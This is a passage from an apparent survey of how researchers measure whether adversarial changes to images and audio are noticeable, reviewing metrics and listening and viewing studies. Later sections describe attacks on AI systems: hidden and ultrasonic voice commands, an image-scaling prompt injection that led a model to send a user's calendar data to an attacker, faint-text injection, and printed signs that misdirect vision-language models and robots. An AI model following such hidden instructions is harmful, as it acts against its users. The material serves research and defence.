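The original LPIPS also gives the features weights learned from people's judgements of similarity, but Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out. A lower score means the pictures are more similar. LPIPS responds to patterns rather than separate pixels, but it relies on the same kind of network that adversarial examples fool. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) often found changes too faint for people to see that reversed which of two pictures the metric rated as closer to a third. *R-LPIPS* (2023) proposes a version meant to resist such attacks.

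### LPIPS as a limit on the attacker

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a model to withstand every change that people cannot see. No formula describes the set of such changes, so they used all changes below some LPIPS distance instead. Their study of whether this substitute was fair is one of the most careful in the field.

Participants on Mechanical Turk saw one version of a picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the other version for a second. They answered "same" or "different". The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. When the two pictures were identical, people answered "different" 4.1% of the time. An attack's average LPIPS distance correlated closely with its share of "different" answers, at 0.94 for the best network, an old classifier called AlexNet. L2 correlated less well than LPIPS calculated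 with an untrained network.

That correlation is between averages for whole attacks, and the weakest and strongest attacks differed enormously, so it doesn't show that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice the change in a particular picture. Limiting LPIPS doesn't guarantee that a change will go unnoticed either. The researchers designed two attacks and limited both to an LPIPS of 0.5. People answered "different" for 9% of pairs from one and 27% from the other. The paper calls the second attack imperceptible, but 27% is more than six times the rate for identical pairs.

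LPIPS did better as a way to train models. A classifier trained against LPIPS-limited attacks kept 32.5% accuracy when it had to withstand five other types of attack on each picture, compared with 12.3% for one trained against L2-limited attacks. A limit can evidently be useful for training even if it doesn't match the point at which people notice a change.

### What newer comparisons found

Work from 2025 and 2026 makes it harder to trust any single metric. *SCOOTER* (2025) compared 15 metrics with people's ratings of individual pictures from six attacks that do not limit how much each pixel can change. TOPIQ did best overall. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for one attack, where 1 would be perfect agreement. No metric got above 0.27 for the other five attacks, and the order of the metrics changed from one attack to the next.

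These correlations are much lower than the 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues reported, but they measure something different. Pictures from a single attack vary much less than pictures from attacks of different strengths, which lowers any correlation. In addition, people in *SCOOTER* rated how real a picture looked, while the metrics measured its distance from the original. A picture can be far from its original and still look real. The low correlations are therefore partly evidence that metrics of imperceptibility shouldn't be used to judge plausibility.

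An Lp limit is also a poor measure of how altered a picture looks. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people saw pictures from four attacks, all with an L∞ limit of 16, and picked the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% from each of two others.

Metrics can also give conflicting results. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average LPIPS of 0.24 and an SSIM of 0.63 at an L∞ limit of 16. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports about the same LPIPS for one of its attacks, but an SSIM of about 0.96. The second paper calls its attack "reasonably imperceptible". *RAID* avoids the word even for its weakest setting, where LPIPS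 is 0.09, because a low score shows only that the measured distortion is low. *RAID*'s position is stronger, since neither metric has a known threshold at which people stop noticing the changes.

### Choosing and reporting a metric

The metric should match the standard the attack has to meet. PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and colour difference all compare a picture with its reference, which suits a claim of imperceptibility. If the viewer will never have the reference, a no-reference metric such as NIQE or BRISQUE is more suitable, because it measures how far a single picture departs from the statistics of natural photographs. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses both kinds. It notes that the first kind doesn't work for one rival attack, which generates its picture from scratch, because the metrics then compare two different pictures of the same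 sort of object.

A reader can only interpret a score along with the details behind it:

- The pixel scale and the picture size. An L2 of 6 is a heavy change to a 32-pixel picture on a scale of 0 to 1, and next to nothing on a scale of 0 to 255.
- What L0 counts. Some papers count pixels and others count colour values, which can differ by a factor of three.
- The network behind LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues found that distances from AlexNet tend to be about twice those from a newer network, ResNet-50.
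- The spread of scores and the worst examples, as well as the average. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025), which studies edits meant to remove watermarks, shows the same edits affecting one picture much more visibly than another.

When a change is confined to one area, the score should cover only that area. Dutta and Zhang did this for patches that take up 14% of the picture. One older type of patch, not designed to blend in, had an SSIM of about 0.01 within the patch. Averaged over the whole picture, the SSIM would be about 0.86, almost the same as the 0.85 that *RAID* reports for changes of at most 8 levels spread over the entire picture. A high whole-image SSIM for a patch attack therefore suggests that the metric was badly chosen.

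Another warning sign is a paper that reports only the metric its attack was designed to keep low. The attack may have exploited a flaw in the metric instead of becoming harder to see. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) notes this risk and reports nine metrics in response. That makes it harder for an attack to do well by exploiting one of them, but without a known threshold of visibility, the scores still don't show whether anyone would notice the change. Full-size copies of the altered images, including the worst-scoring ones, let readers check whether images with good scores have visible flaws, such as a blotch in the sky.

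## Measuring the change in a sound

Like image papers, audio papers often report a number calculated from the original and altered versions instead of a test with people. Many of these numbers are in decibels, but they measure different things, so the same recording can score well on one and poorly on another.

### Comparing levels

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the carrier with the power of the perturbation over the whole recording, where power is the average squared sample value. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) gives it in an equivalent form:

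SNR = 20 × log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

Here x is the carrier, δ is the perturbation, and ‖ ‖ is the L2 norm. A higher SNR means a fainter perturbation. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and at 30 dB the perturbation has about 3.2% of the carrier's amplitude, or 0.1% of its power. Unlike PSNR, SNR depends on the carrier's actual power, so the same perturbation has a lower SNR in a quiet recording than in a loud one.

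To calculate segmental SNR, software cuts the recording into frames, typically 10 to 30 milliseconds long, calculates an SNR in decibels for each, and averages the results. A quiet frame counts as much as a loud one. A silent frame would have an SNR of minus infinity, so the software usually limits each frame's value, often to between −10 and 35 dB, or leaves silent frames out. Two papers that treat silence differently can report quite different values for the same file.

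Carlini and Wagner used peak relative loudness, which depends only on the largest sample in each waveform:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 × log₁₀(max|δ|) − 20 × log₁₀(max|x|)

This measure is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the carrier, and a lower value means a fainter perturbation. Because it compares peaks, their average of −31 dB is not the same as an SNR of 31 dB. One shouted word or click raises the carrier's peak and lowers the measured value, though the perturbation is just as loud in the rest of the recording. Their results also vary widely, with a 95% interval from −45 to −15 dB. At −15 dB, the perturbation's peak is about 18% of the carrier's. With classical music as the carrier, the average was −20 dB.

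### What an average hides

The faint grain in the earlier image example changed every pixel value by 8 out of 255. The same fraction of full amplitude in a 16-bit recording is about 1,028 units out of 32,767. If every sample moves up or down by that much, the perturbation's level is 20 × log₁₀(8/255), or about −30 dB relative to full amplitude.

Speech is well below full amplitude most of the time. If a recording averages −20 dB and falls to −60 dB in the pauses between words, the SNR is only 10 dB, and in the pauses the noise is 30 dB louder than the carrier. The table compares the metrics for this recording, assuming also that pauses take up a fifth of it and that the loudest sample is at 80% of full amplitude.

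| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Perturbation relative to full amplitude | −30 dB |
| Peak relative loudness | −28 dB |
| SNR over the whole recording | 10 dB |
| Segmental SNR, with no limit on any frame | 3 dB |
| SNR in the pauses | −30 dB |

The peak figure is within 3 dB of Carlini and Wagner's average, yet anyone would hear this noise between the words. Even an SNR of 30 dB would put the noise at −50 dB, 10 dB above the level of the pauses.

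*TransferBreaker* (2026) adds perturbations to about four hours of Polish speech at an SNR of 27 dB, which gives them about 1/500 of the speech's power. Their energy hardly varies over time, so they sound like a steady hiss. According to the paper, the hiss may be faintly audible in pauses.

SNR can also make a harmless change look large. Turning a whole recording down by 1 dB changes every sample by 11% and gives an SNR of about 19 dB, which is lower than the SNR for the hiss in *TransferBreaker*. But few people would notice the difference in volume, and the change would add no sound to the pauses.

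### Predicting quality and intelligibility

Speech engineers developed other metrics to judge telephone lines, hearing aids and synthetic voices. Attack papers use several of them, as do papers on protective perturbations, such as *CloneShield* (2025), which is about preventing voice cloning. The three most relevant metrics all need the reference recording.

Mel-cepstral distance compares the overall shape of the two spectra, which largely determines the timbre of a voice. Software measures the energy of each short frame in bands spaced according to perceived pitch (the mel scale), takes logarithms, and summarises the result in a small set of coefficients. With c and c′ as the coefficients of the two versions, the distance for one frame is usually

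(10 / ln 10) × √(2 × Σ(c − c′)²)

The score is the average over all frames, in decibels. Zero means the coefficients match. Many implementations leave out the coefficient for overall loudness, so a change in volume may not affect the score. The metric is useful for checking whether a voice has kept its character, but it has no established value at which people start to hear a difference.

PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) predicts how listeners would rate the quality of speech. It aligns the original and altered recordings in time, equalises their levels, converts both into an approximation of what the ear passes to the brain, and compares the results. PESQ's original scale runs from about −0.5 to 4.5, and higher scores mean better quality. The wideband version, which is common for 16 kHz speech, runs from roughly 1.0 to 4.6, so readers need to know which version produced a score.

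Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) predicts how much of the speech people would understand. It measures how closely the rise and fall of loudness in each frequency band matches the reference over stretches of about 0.4 seconds. Scores normally lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better. The standard calculation removes silent frames first, so it leaves out the pauses, where noise is easiest to hear.

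| Metric | What it compares with the reference | Scale | Smaller change means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | Total power | Decibels, no fixed limits | Higher |
| Segmental SNR | Power in each short frame | Decibels, often limited to −10 to 35 per frame | Higher |
| Peak relative loudness | The largest sample | Decibels, usually negative | Lower |
| Mel-cepstral distance | Shape of the spectrum | Decibels, from 0 upwards | Lower |
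| PESQ | Predicted sound quality | About −0.5 to 4.5, or 1.0 to 4.6 for wideband | Higher |
| STOI | Predicted intelligibility | 0 to 1 | Higher |

A high STOI is not evidence that people would fail to notice a perturbation, because speech can be intelligible and still have audible noise. The recordings in *TransferBreaker* scored 0.97 on STOI but only 3.0 on PESQ, mainly because of the noise between words. The gap is even wider in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026), where one set of altered speech had a STOI of about 0.90 and a PESQ of about 1.7. That paper also cautions that both metrics are less informative when the carrier is music, because they were designed for speech.

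### Calculating what a carrier can cover

None of these metrics gives a level below which a perturbation is inaudible. Models of auditory masking attempt to do so, based on decades of listening experiments that measured how well loud sounds hide fainter ones near them in frequency. Qin and colleagues used such a model to calculate a masking threshold for each moment of the carrier, below which a perturbation should go unheard. The calculation has seven steps:

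1. Take the short-time spectrum of the carrier, as for a spectrogram, in windows of 2,048 samples with a new window every 512 samples. In 16 kHz audio, each window lasts 128 milliseconds.
2. Assume a playback level. A file does not determine how loudly anyone will play it, so shift all the decibel values until the carrier's strongest component is at 96 dB.
3. Find the maskers, the components strong enough to hide others. Each must be a peak in the spectrum, lie above the level that people can hear in silence, and be the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides most of the range of hearing into 24 bands that roughly match how finely the ear separates frequencies.
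4. Calculate an individual threshold for each masker. For a masker with level L at position b on the Bark scale, the threshold at a distance of d Barks is L − 6.025 − 0.275b − s × d. The slope s is 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies. Towards higher frequencies it is 27 dB minus 0.37 for every decibel by which L exceeds 40.
5. Calculate the threshold in quiet, the faintest level that people can hear at each frequency with no other sound present. The standard formula gives about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB near 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive.
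6. Combine the thresholds. Convert them all from decibels to powers, add them up, and convert the total back. Two equal thresholds of 40 dB, for example, combine to give 43 dB.
7. Test the perturbation. Calculate its spectrum in the same windows, shift it by the same number of decibels as the carrier, and compare it with the combined threshold at every frequency. If every component is below the threshold, the model predicts that nobody will hear it.

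For example, a 70 dB component at 1,000 Hz hides sounds of up to about 62 dB at the same frequency. It hides sounds of up to 46 dB one Bark higher, near 1,170 Hz, but only up to 35 dB one Bark lower, near 850 Hz. To stay inaudible, a perturbation can therefore be quite strong at or just above the frequency of a louder sound, but must be extremely faint where the original audio has little energy.

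Qin and colleagues cautiously treated every masker as a pure tone. Noise-like maskers cover other sounds better than pure tones do, so this choice keeps the threshold low. However, their method penalised the average amount by which the perturbation exceeded the threshold, and a low average does not guarantee that every component passed the test in step 7. A paper that uses this kind of penalty should also report how often and how far the finished perturbation exceeds the threshold.

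### How the masked recordings fared with listeners

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk and removed three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each person completed 20 tasks in one of three experiments. The researchers asked participants to wear headphones and let them replay the clips as often as they liked. The table compares the masked perturbations with those made by Carlini and Wagner's method, which limits only the perturbation's peak amplitude.

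| Task and answer | Unaltered speech | Masked perturbation | Peak-limited perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear one clip: "it has background noise" | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Hear a clip and its reference: chose the reference as more natural | – | 66% | 82% |
| Hear a clip and its reference: "they are identical" | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Masking worked much better than limiting the peak. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, so people who heard a single clip did not reliably find the masked versions noisier. This is fairly strong evidence that the recordings are inconspicuous, because the listeners had been asked to listen for noise, though a study of this size could miss a small difference.

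The other two tasks measure imperceptibility, and the masked recordings fell short on both. The baseline for the 76% in the last row is 85%, the share who called two copies of the same file identical, not 100%. Participants also improved slightly with practice and were about 3% better at telling altered from unaltered speech in the second half of the session.

The advantage mostly disappeared when the attack had to work despite echoes in a simulated room. People heard noise in 83% of those recordings, even though the perturbations were again shaped by the masking threshold. They reported noise in 6% of the unaltered clips, compared with 19% before. The researchers thought the obviously noisy clips had made the clean ones easier to recognise.

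### Where the model departs from real listening

The calculation treats everything inside a 128-millisecond window as simultaneous, but masking also depends on which sound comes first. *Disappeared Command* (Xu, Zhu and Yang, 2022) reports that a loud sound masks a fainter one for only about 20 milliseconds before it starts. After it stops, the effect fades over 100 to 200 milliseconds. If a word begins near the end of a window, the calculation can therefore treat noise up to a tenth of a second earlier as masked, even though a listener would hear it in the pause before the word. Audio engineers call the same problem in compression pre-echo, and they deal with it by switching to shorter windows around sudden sounds.

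The assumed playback level is another weakness. Turning the volume up can reveal noise that was hidden only by the threshold in quiet, especially in pauses. Turning it down can also reveal noise, because a weaker masker covers a narrower range of higher frequencies. By the formula in step 4, a 96 dB component at 1,000 Hz hides an 80 dB perturbation one Bark higher. If the listener lowers the volume by 26 dB, the masker falls to 70 dB and the perturbation to 54 dB, but the masking threshold there is now 46 dB, 8 dB below the perturbation. Other sounds in the recording might still cover it, but we can no longer conclude that from the original calculation.

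Audio equipment changes the balance between frequencies. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues represent microphones and rooms as filters that strengthen some bands and weaken others. If a small loudspeaker barely reproduces a bass note, the note may no longer hide a perturbation at a slightly higher frequency. This effect is weaker when the note and the perturbation are in the same narrow band, because the loudspeaker reduces both by similar amounts.

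The formula for the threshold in quiet describes people with good hearing in a silent place. Someone with hearing loss, or someone listening on a train, will miss sounds that the formula treats as audible, while a trained listener may hear some that it treats as inaudible. A perturbation that is inaudible by this formula is therefore a promising candidate for a listening test. A paper should report the playback level and equipment used in that test.

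Formats such as MP3 save space by storing sounds below the masking threshold coarsely or discarding them, so compression can remove a perturbation hidden there. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* explains that a perturbation's energy has to be in bands that matter to listeners if it is to survive, and that PESQ penalises noise in those same bands. Defenders can use the same principle by filtering out whatever people can't hear before a model processes the recording, which forces the attacker to use sounds above the threshold. A listening test on the file as the attacker made it does not show how noticeable the perturbation is after a messaging service compresses the file, so researchers need to test both concealment and attack success on the compressed version.

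### Do the metrics agree with listeners?

Vadillo and Santana (2020) tested the usual way of measuring perturbations in speech in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*. Earlier work had treated a peak relative loudness below −32 dB as acceptable. Vadillo and Santana made perturbations for one-second voice commands such as "yes" and "stop", each designed to work on any recording of a given word. For every class of recording except silence, between 89% and 99% of the altered clips were below the limit.

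The researchers then measured the spoken part and the background separately. They defined the spoken part as the continuous stretch containing 95% of the recording's energy, and used the average amplitude of the samples instead of the largest. In the background, most clips now scored above −32 dB, and about half scored above −20 dB. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Command Classification*, a web page with sample recordings, includes a clip that scores −32 dB by the usual measure and −8 dB by the background measure.

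In the listening experiment, eighteen people first rated single clips from 1 (clearly artificial noise) to 5 (clearly no artificial disturbance). Unaltered clips got a 4 or 5 in 65.5% of cases, and altered clips in 33%. The participants then took an ABX test, in which they heard the two versions of a clip, A and B, followed by a repeat of one of them, X, and had to say which it was, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

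| Loudness of the original clip | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 97.2% | 85–99% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 78–98% |
| Loud | 55.6% | 38–72% |

Vadillo and Santana concluded that the customary metrics are unreliable and that people could not distinguish the altered versions of loud clips from the originals. The first conclusion is well supported, since listeners nearly always identified the altered versions of quiet and medium clips. But the preprint gives the −32 dB results for a large set of clips, not for the ones people heard, so some of the quiet clips might have exceeded the limit. The second conclusion is too strong, because each row comes from six people with six trials each, and the interval for loud clips extends to a 72% success rate, well above guessing. Vadillo and Santana also chose this type of perturbation because it needs more distortion. Initial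 trials had convinced them that perturbations tailored to a single recording were imperceptible, so the detection rates don't apply to those.

Reports of this work differ on the number of participants because there are two versions. The preprint has 18. The journal version, by Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022), the same two researchers under their full surnames, has 36 and reaches the same conclusion about the metrics. A University of the Basque Country news release, *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning* (2021), also gives 36. The most likely explanation is that the researchers enlarged the experiment before publication, although neither the journal abstract nor the news release mentions the smaller number. The percentages in the table come from the 18-person version, not the 36-person one. The preprint also has 36 ABX answers for each loudness level,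 which are easy to mistake for 36 participants.

Other studies support the warning about SNR. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 20 people rated speech with adversarial perturbations and speech with white noise of the same energy, and therefore the same SNR. They consistently preferred the adversarial versions, especially at higher strengths.

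*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, with 200 volunteers and 18,000 pairs of music clips. The rank correlation between SNR and people's similarity ratings was only 0.18. The best existing metric reached 0.35 on the same ratings, and 0.44 when people instead chose which of two altered clips sounded closer to the original.

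However, those clips had generic alterations meant to stand in for attacks, including pitch shifts of up to five semitones and speed changes of up to 20%. SNR compares the waveforms sample by sample, so it becomes almost meaningless once the speed changes, much as L2 did when the picture moved sideways by one pixel. The low correlation is good evidence against using SNR to compare different kinds of alteration, but weaker evidence against using it to compare two levels of the same hiss.

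An attack can also fool metrics based on neural networks. In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) altered speech to mislead UTMOS, a network that predicts sound quality without a reference. UTMOS continued to give high scores to altered speech that had a low PESQ score. They chose PESQ because other neural network metrics might be just as easy to fool, but they treated it only as a proxy for screening samples before a listening test.

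If a paper publishes uncompressed copies of the original and altered audio, a reader can check how loud the perturbation is in quiet moments without using these metrics. Subtracting the original from the altered file, sample by sample, leaves only the perturbation. The reader can then compare its level with the original's during the longest pause.

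## How seeing and hearing differ as checks on media

Noise is easiest to notice in the pauses of a recording or the flat parts of a picture, such as a bare wall or a clear sky. *VIP* (2025) describes a way to stop models from detecting parts of a photograph that its owner wants kept private. With an L∞ limit of 0.2 (51 of 255 levels, on the usual scale of 0 to 1), the altered pictures scored worse for similarity to the originals than pictures made with no limit. *VIP* attributes this to texture, because a single limit for the whole picture doesn't account for how easily changes show in flat areas.

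An attacker can avoid this problem more easily with pictures than with speech. A photograph of gravel has no smooth areas, while nearly all natural speech has pauses. Music can cover the pauses, but a song is out of place in many settings where a voice would be normal.

### Looking again and listening again

A picture stays still, so a suspicious viewer can enlarge it and search it piece by piece. A viewer who has the original can also put the two side by side or flick between them. A sound is gone once it has played, so people comparing two recordings have to hear one after the other and rely on their memory of the first.

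A test can therefore be much stricter than real life. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues could not stop participants from replaying the disguised commands, and paid them a bonus for each correct transcription. The researchers pointed out that a device's owner might hear a real attack only once. For pictures, the equivalent choices are how long people may look and whether they may zoom in.

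Sight and hearing also differ in who encounters the media. People can look away from a picture or never open it, but they hear whatever is playing in the room. Carlini and colleagues call voice a broadcast channel because anyone who can make a sound near a device can try to give it a command. Everyone else within earshot hears the same sound, including people who don't use the device. If the sound plays through headphones, only the wearer can notice it.

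### Speech that people hear but cannot follow

People can tell that a sound is speech without understanding it. Carlini and colleagues took advantage of this with software that removes features of a spoken command that people rely on but speech recognition software ignores. They aimed only to stop people from understanding the result, which is clearly audible.

Mechanical Turk workers transcribed normal and garbled commands, and the researchers counted a command as understood if the transcription matched its meaning. The researchers made the first three garbled commands in the table without inside knowledge of the recognition software. For the last row, they used full knowledge of a different, open-source system.

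| Command | Normal version understood | Garbled version understood |
|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 87% | 94% |
| Commands made with full knowledge of the software | 74% | 0.3% (1 of 377) |

The researchers believed their garbled "call 911" was unintelligible, but listeners could understand it. Attackers and researchers are evidently poor judges of whether people can understand their own recordings.

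In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues put a garbled command between two ordinary spoken phrases. Only 24% of participants tried to transcribe it, so the researchers concluded that most did not think it was speech. But someone who heard a voice and couldn't make out any words might also have left it out.

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, tested this with five experiments of 100 recruits each, using clips made by the same method. In the first experiment, people heard each clip forwards and backwards and had to say which version contained English. They were right 70.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When participants judged one clip at a time, 62.2% of their answers were correct. Other participants chose the missing last word of a well-known phrase and were right 67.8% of the time, or chose the answer to a spoken arithmetic problem such as "six minus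 two" and were right 64.6% of the time.

These results show that people understood more of the speech than their transcriptions suggested, but not that they understood most of it. If participants either knew the answer to a sum or guessed, a score of 64.6% means they knew it about 29% of the time. They had also been told that the clips contained hidden English, which a bystander would not know. Replaying doesn't seem to explain the results, since people who heard a phrase only once before choosing its last word got 69.8% right. However, those clips may have been easier than the ones people chose to replay.

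Understanding only part of a clip can be enough to reveal the command. Lepori and Firestone give the example of a phone owner who hears mostly nonsense but catches "9-1-1", and so knows what the phone is about to do. A listening test should therefore include separate questions about whether a clip sounded odd, whether it contained speech, and what the words were.

| Difference between the senses | Consequence for the standard | Consequence for the test |
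|---|---|---|
| A picture stays still and a sound passes | A picture may have to withstand a long search, while a sound may only have to get past one hearing | Report viewing time, zoom and replays, and match them to the real setting |
| A viewer can look away, but a listener hears what is in the room | A sound may have to be inconspicuous to bystanders as well as to the user | Test some listeners while they are busy with another task |
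| Smooth areas expose changes in pictures, and silence exposes them in sounds | The file has to meet the standard in its most exposed part | Include plain pictures and speech with pauses, and report their results separately |
| People can hear speech without understanding it | An unintelligible command may still be conspicuous | Ask about oddness, speech and wording in separate questions |

### When the person and the model receive different things

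The metrics and tests so far assume that the person and the model receive the same file. If they receive different files, even a very large perturbation can go unnoticed.

Song and Mittal observed in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) that a device's owner can hear a garbled command and become suspicious. They avoided this by using ultrasound, sound above the upper limit of human hearing at about 20 kHz. So did Zhang, Zhang and colleagues in *DolphinAttack* (2017), who shifted spoken commands into this range and tested them on 16 models of phone, smart speaker and other voice-controlled devices. The attack worked on nearly all of them, at distances ranging from 2 to 175 cm.

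The ultrasonic attack works because microphones are slightly imperfect and add a faint component proportional to the square of the signal. When the signal contains two ultrasonic tones, squaring it produces a tone at the difference between their frequencies, which can be low enough to fall within the range of speech. The microphone therefore creates an audible-frequency command from sound that nobody in the room could hear.

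Zhang and colleagues measured this ultrasound at 125 dB from 10 cm away. If it weakens with distance in the usual way, it is still about 105 dB at one metre, compared with around 60 dB for ordinary conversation at that distance. An SNR calculated from the air pressure in the room would be about −45 dB, far worse than for any of the recordings in the previous section. SNR is useless here because it gives full weight to frequencies that people cannot hear.

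Even so, a claim that an attack is inaudible has to be checked with the actual equipment and listeners. Zhang and colleagues avoided the range from 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear it. When they played the commands from a phone, some energy leaked below 20 kHz at certain settings and sounded like crickets. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) warns that several uncoordinated ultrasonic sources can also create audible by-products.

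An attacker can use ultrasound to send a command to a microphone in a room, but cannot hide an ultrasonic command in an ordinary voice message, because a recording with 16,000 samples per second cannot contain any frequency above 8 kHz. Once a microphone has converted the command, the device's recording contains it at frequencies that people can hear. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple program could distinguish such recordings from normal ones in all 14 test clips, although every clip contained the same phrase.

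When software shrinks an image before passing it to a model, the model can receive something the user did not see. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). Its pictures look harmless at full size, but an instruction appears when the software scales them down. The attack worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant on a phone, and on Genspark, an AI agent service. In one demonstration, the user uploaded a picture to Google's command-line tool, and the model followed the hidden instruction and sent the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool had no preview, and its settings let the model send the data without the user's approval.

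Metrics calculated on the full-size picture can understate how much an attack changes the smaller picture the model receives. Suppose the software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who alters only those pixels changes about 6% of the full-size picture but every pixel of the small one. The PSNR of the full-size picture is therefore 12 dB higher than that of the small one. Real software usually blends neighbouring pixels, but it may give some of them much more weight than others.

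Zooming in may reveal odd specks in such a picture, but it won't show the instruction as the model receives it. Trail of Bits recommends either avoiding downscaling or showing users a preview of what the model receives. Vertex AI Studio, one of the tools it tested, displayed the full-size picture instead, so even a careful user would not have seen the version the model received.

People can also miss very faint text that a model may be able to read. On a standard monitor, letters one level darker than a white background are less than 1% dimmer than it, too little for people to read text of ordinary size. The pixel values still differ, so increasing the contrast would reveal the words. Whether a model can read them depends on how it processes the picture. On a web page, faintness may make no difference, because a program that reads the page's text directly receives the characters whatever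 their colour.

A study of any of these attacks should show or play people what they would actually see or hear, and separately report what reaches the model. The distance between the original and altered files is not a substitute for either.

### What it costs to print a picture or play a sound

Printing and photographing a picture changes its colours and viewing angle, and adds blur and glare. Playing a sound across a room alters the balance of its frequencies and adds echoes. Small perturbations often don't survive these changes, so attackers tend to need larger ones.

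Qin and colleagues' masked recordings worked every time when used as files, but never in simulated rooms. The versions they built to withstand echoes succeeded about half the time, but most listeners heard noise in them. They saw the same pattern in images, where earlier work had found that physical attacks need more than 16 times as much distortion as digital ones.

In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) played altered speech through a loudspeaker in real rooms. They designed the perturbations to work in many simulated rooms, and in some versions used a model of hearing to limit the noise. They made 20 recordings for each version, discarded any too distorted to play, and played the rest five times each. A recording counted as successful only if the software transcribed the attacker's whole sentence correctly. The table gives the results for one room, with the average segmental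 SNR for each version.

| Length of echo the attack allowed for | No hearing limit | With hearing limit |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 of 20 worked, 7.6 dB | 0 of 20 worked, 11.5 dB |
| Medium | 5 of 20 worked, 7.7 dB | 0 of 20 worked, 10.4 dB |
| Long | 2 of 20 worked, 3.2 dB | 2 of 20 worked, 5.5 dB |

The hearing limit made the perturbations fainter, but the only limited version that worked at all was the noisiest of the three. At 5.5 dB, the perturbation has more than a quarter of the carrier's power in a typical frame. Schönherr and colleagues note that segmental SNR counts all the added noise, including noise that the carrier hides, so the audible part is smaller. The counts are too small to rank the versions with confidence. In another test, one of 20 recordings worked when the loudspeaker was outside the room with the door open, so listeners may not be able to see the source of such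 a sound.

A similar loss occurs with images. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that adversarial patches lowered an object detector's confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 when added digitally, but only to 0.90 when printed as stickers. The printed patches therefore lost about three-quarters of their effect.

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a larger change, an adversarial pattern covering a vehicle, succeeded in 54% of cases on average, compared with 7% for a digital attack that spread a limited change over the whole image. The paper attributes the digital attack's lower success both to its perturbation budget and to the fact that much of the change fell on parts of the scene that the models mostly ignore. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the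 change's size.

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) points out that physical attacks are often conspicuous because they have to survive changes in lighting, pose and distance. But a conspicuous object may still be plausible. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, printed instructions on everyday objects, such as signs and posters, for a model to read through a camera. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on a small ground vehicle. They required the objects to look natural in their surroundings, but only a test with viewers could show whether people accept them. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, found that signs people can easily read also misdirect robots that sort objects, and a perturbation budget isn't useful for attacks like these.

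### Is it harder to hide a change in sound?

Most listeners in Qin and colleagues' study heard noise in speech with a peak-limited perturbation, which supports the audio half of the claim that changes are easier to hide in pictures than in sound.

Simple arithmetic supports the same conclusion. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel, one level out of 255, is hard to see. The same fraction of full amplitude in a recording is −48 dB. In the earlier example of speech whose pauses fall to −60 dB, noise at that level would be 12 dB louder than the pauses and probably audible. But this only shows that sound needs a different limit from pictures, since equal fractions of two unrelated scales need not be equally noticeable.

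There is also good evidence against the claim. When Qin and colleagues shaped the perturbation to suit human hearing, people who heard a single clip no longer reliably found it noisier than unaltered speech. Attacks that use ultrasound can be inaudible. Altered images don't reliably go unnoticed at the limits many attacks use, since people in Redgrave and Czajka's survey caught most alterations made with a limit of 8 levels.

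None of these experiments tested both media on the same people. Qin and colleagues tested only sound, and Redgrave and Czajka tested only images. The tasks and attacks also differed, so the difference between their detection rates is meaningless. A fair comparison would give the same people the same task in both media, adjust the perturbations until people detected them equally often in each, and then compare how often the attacks succeeded.

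The claim is reasonable for speech when the attacker only limits the size of the change, because the noise then continues through the pauses. It is much weaker for perturbations designed around what people can hear, and it doesn't apply when the person and the model receive different signals.

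## Designing a test with people and reading its results

The same recording can pass one test with people and fail another. Qin and colleagues' masked recordings, for example, did well when people heard them alone but not when people also heard the reference. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test.

### Choosing the task

Participants need the original file for comparison if the claim is that a change is imperceptible. They should not have it in a test of whether a file is inconspicuous or plausible, because the person in the real situation wouldn't. The researcher then has to choose what kind of answer to ask for.

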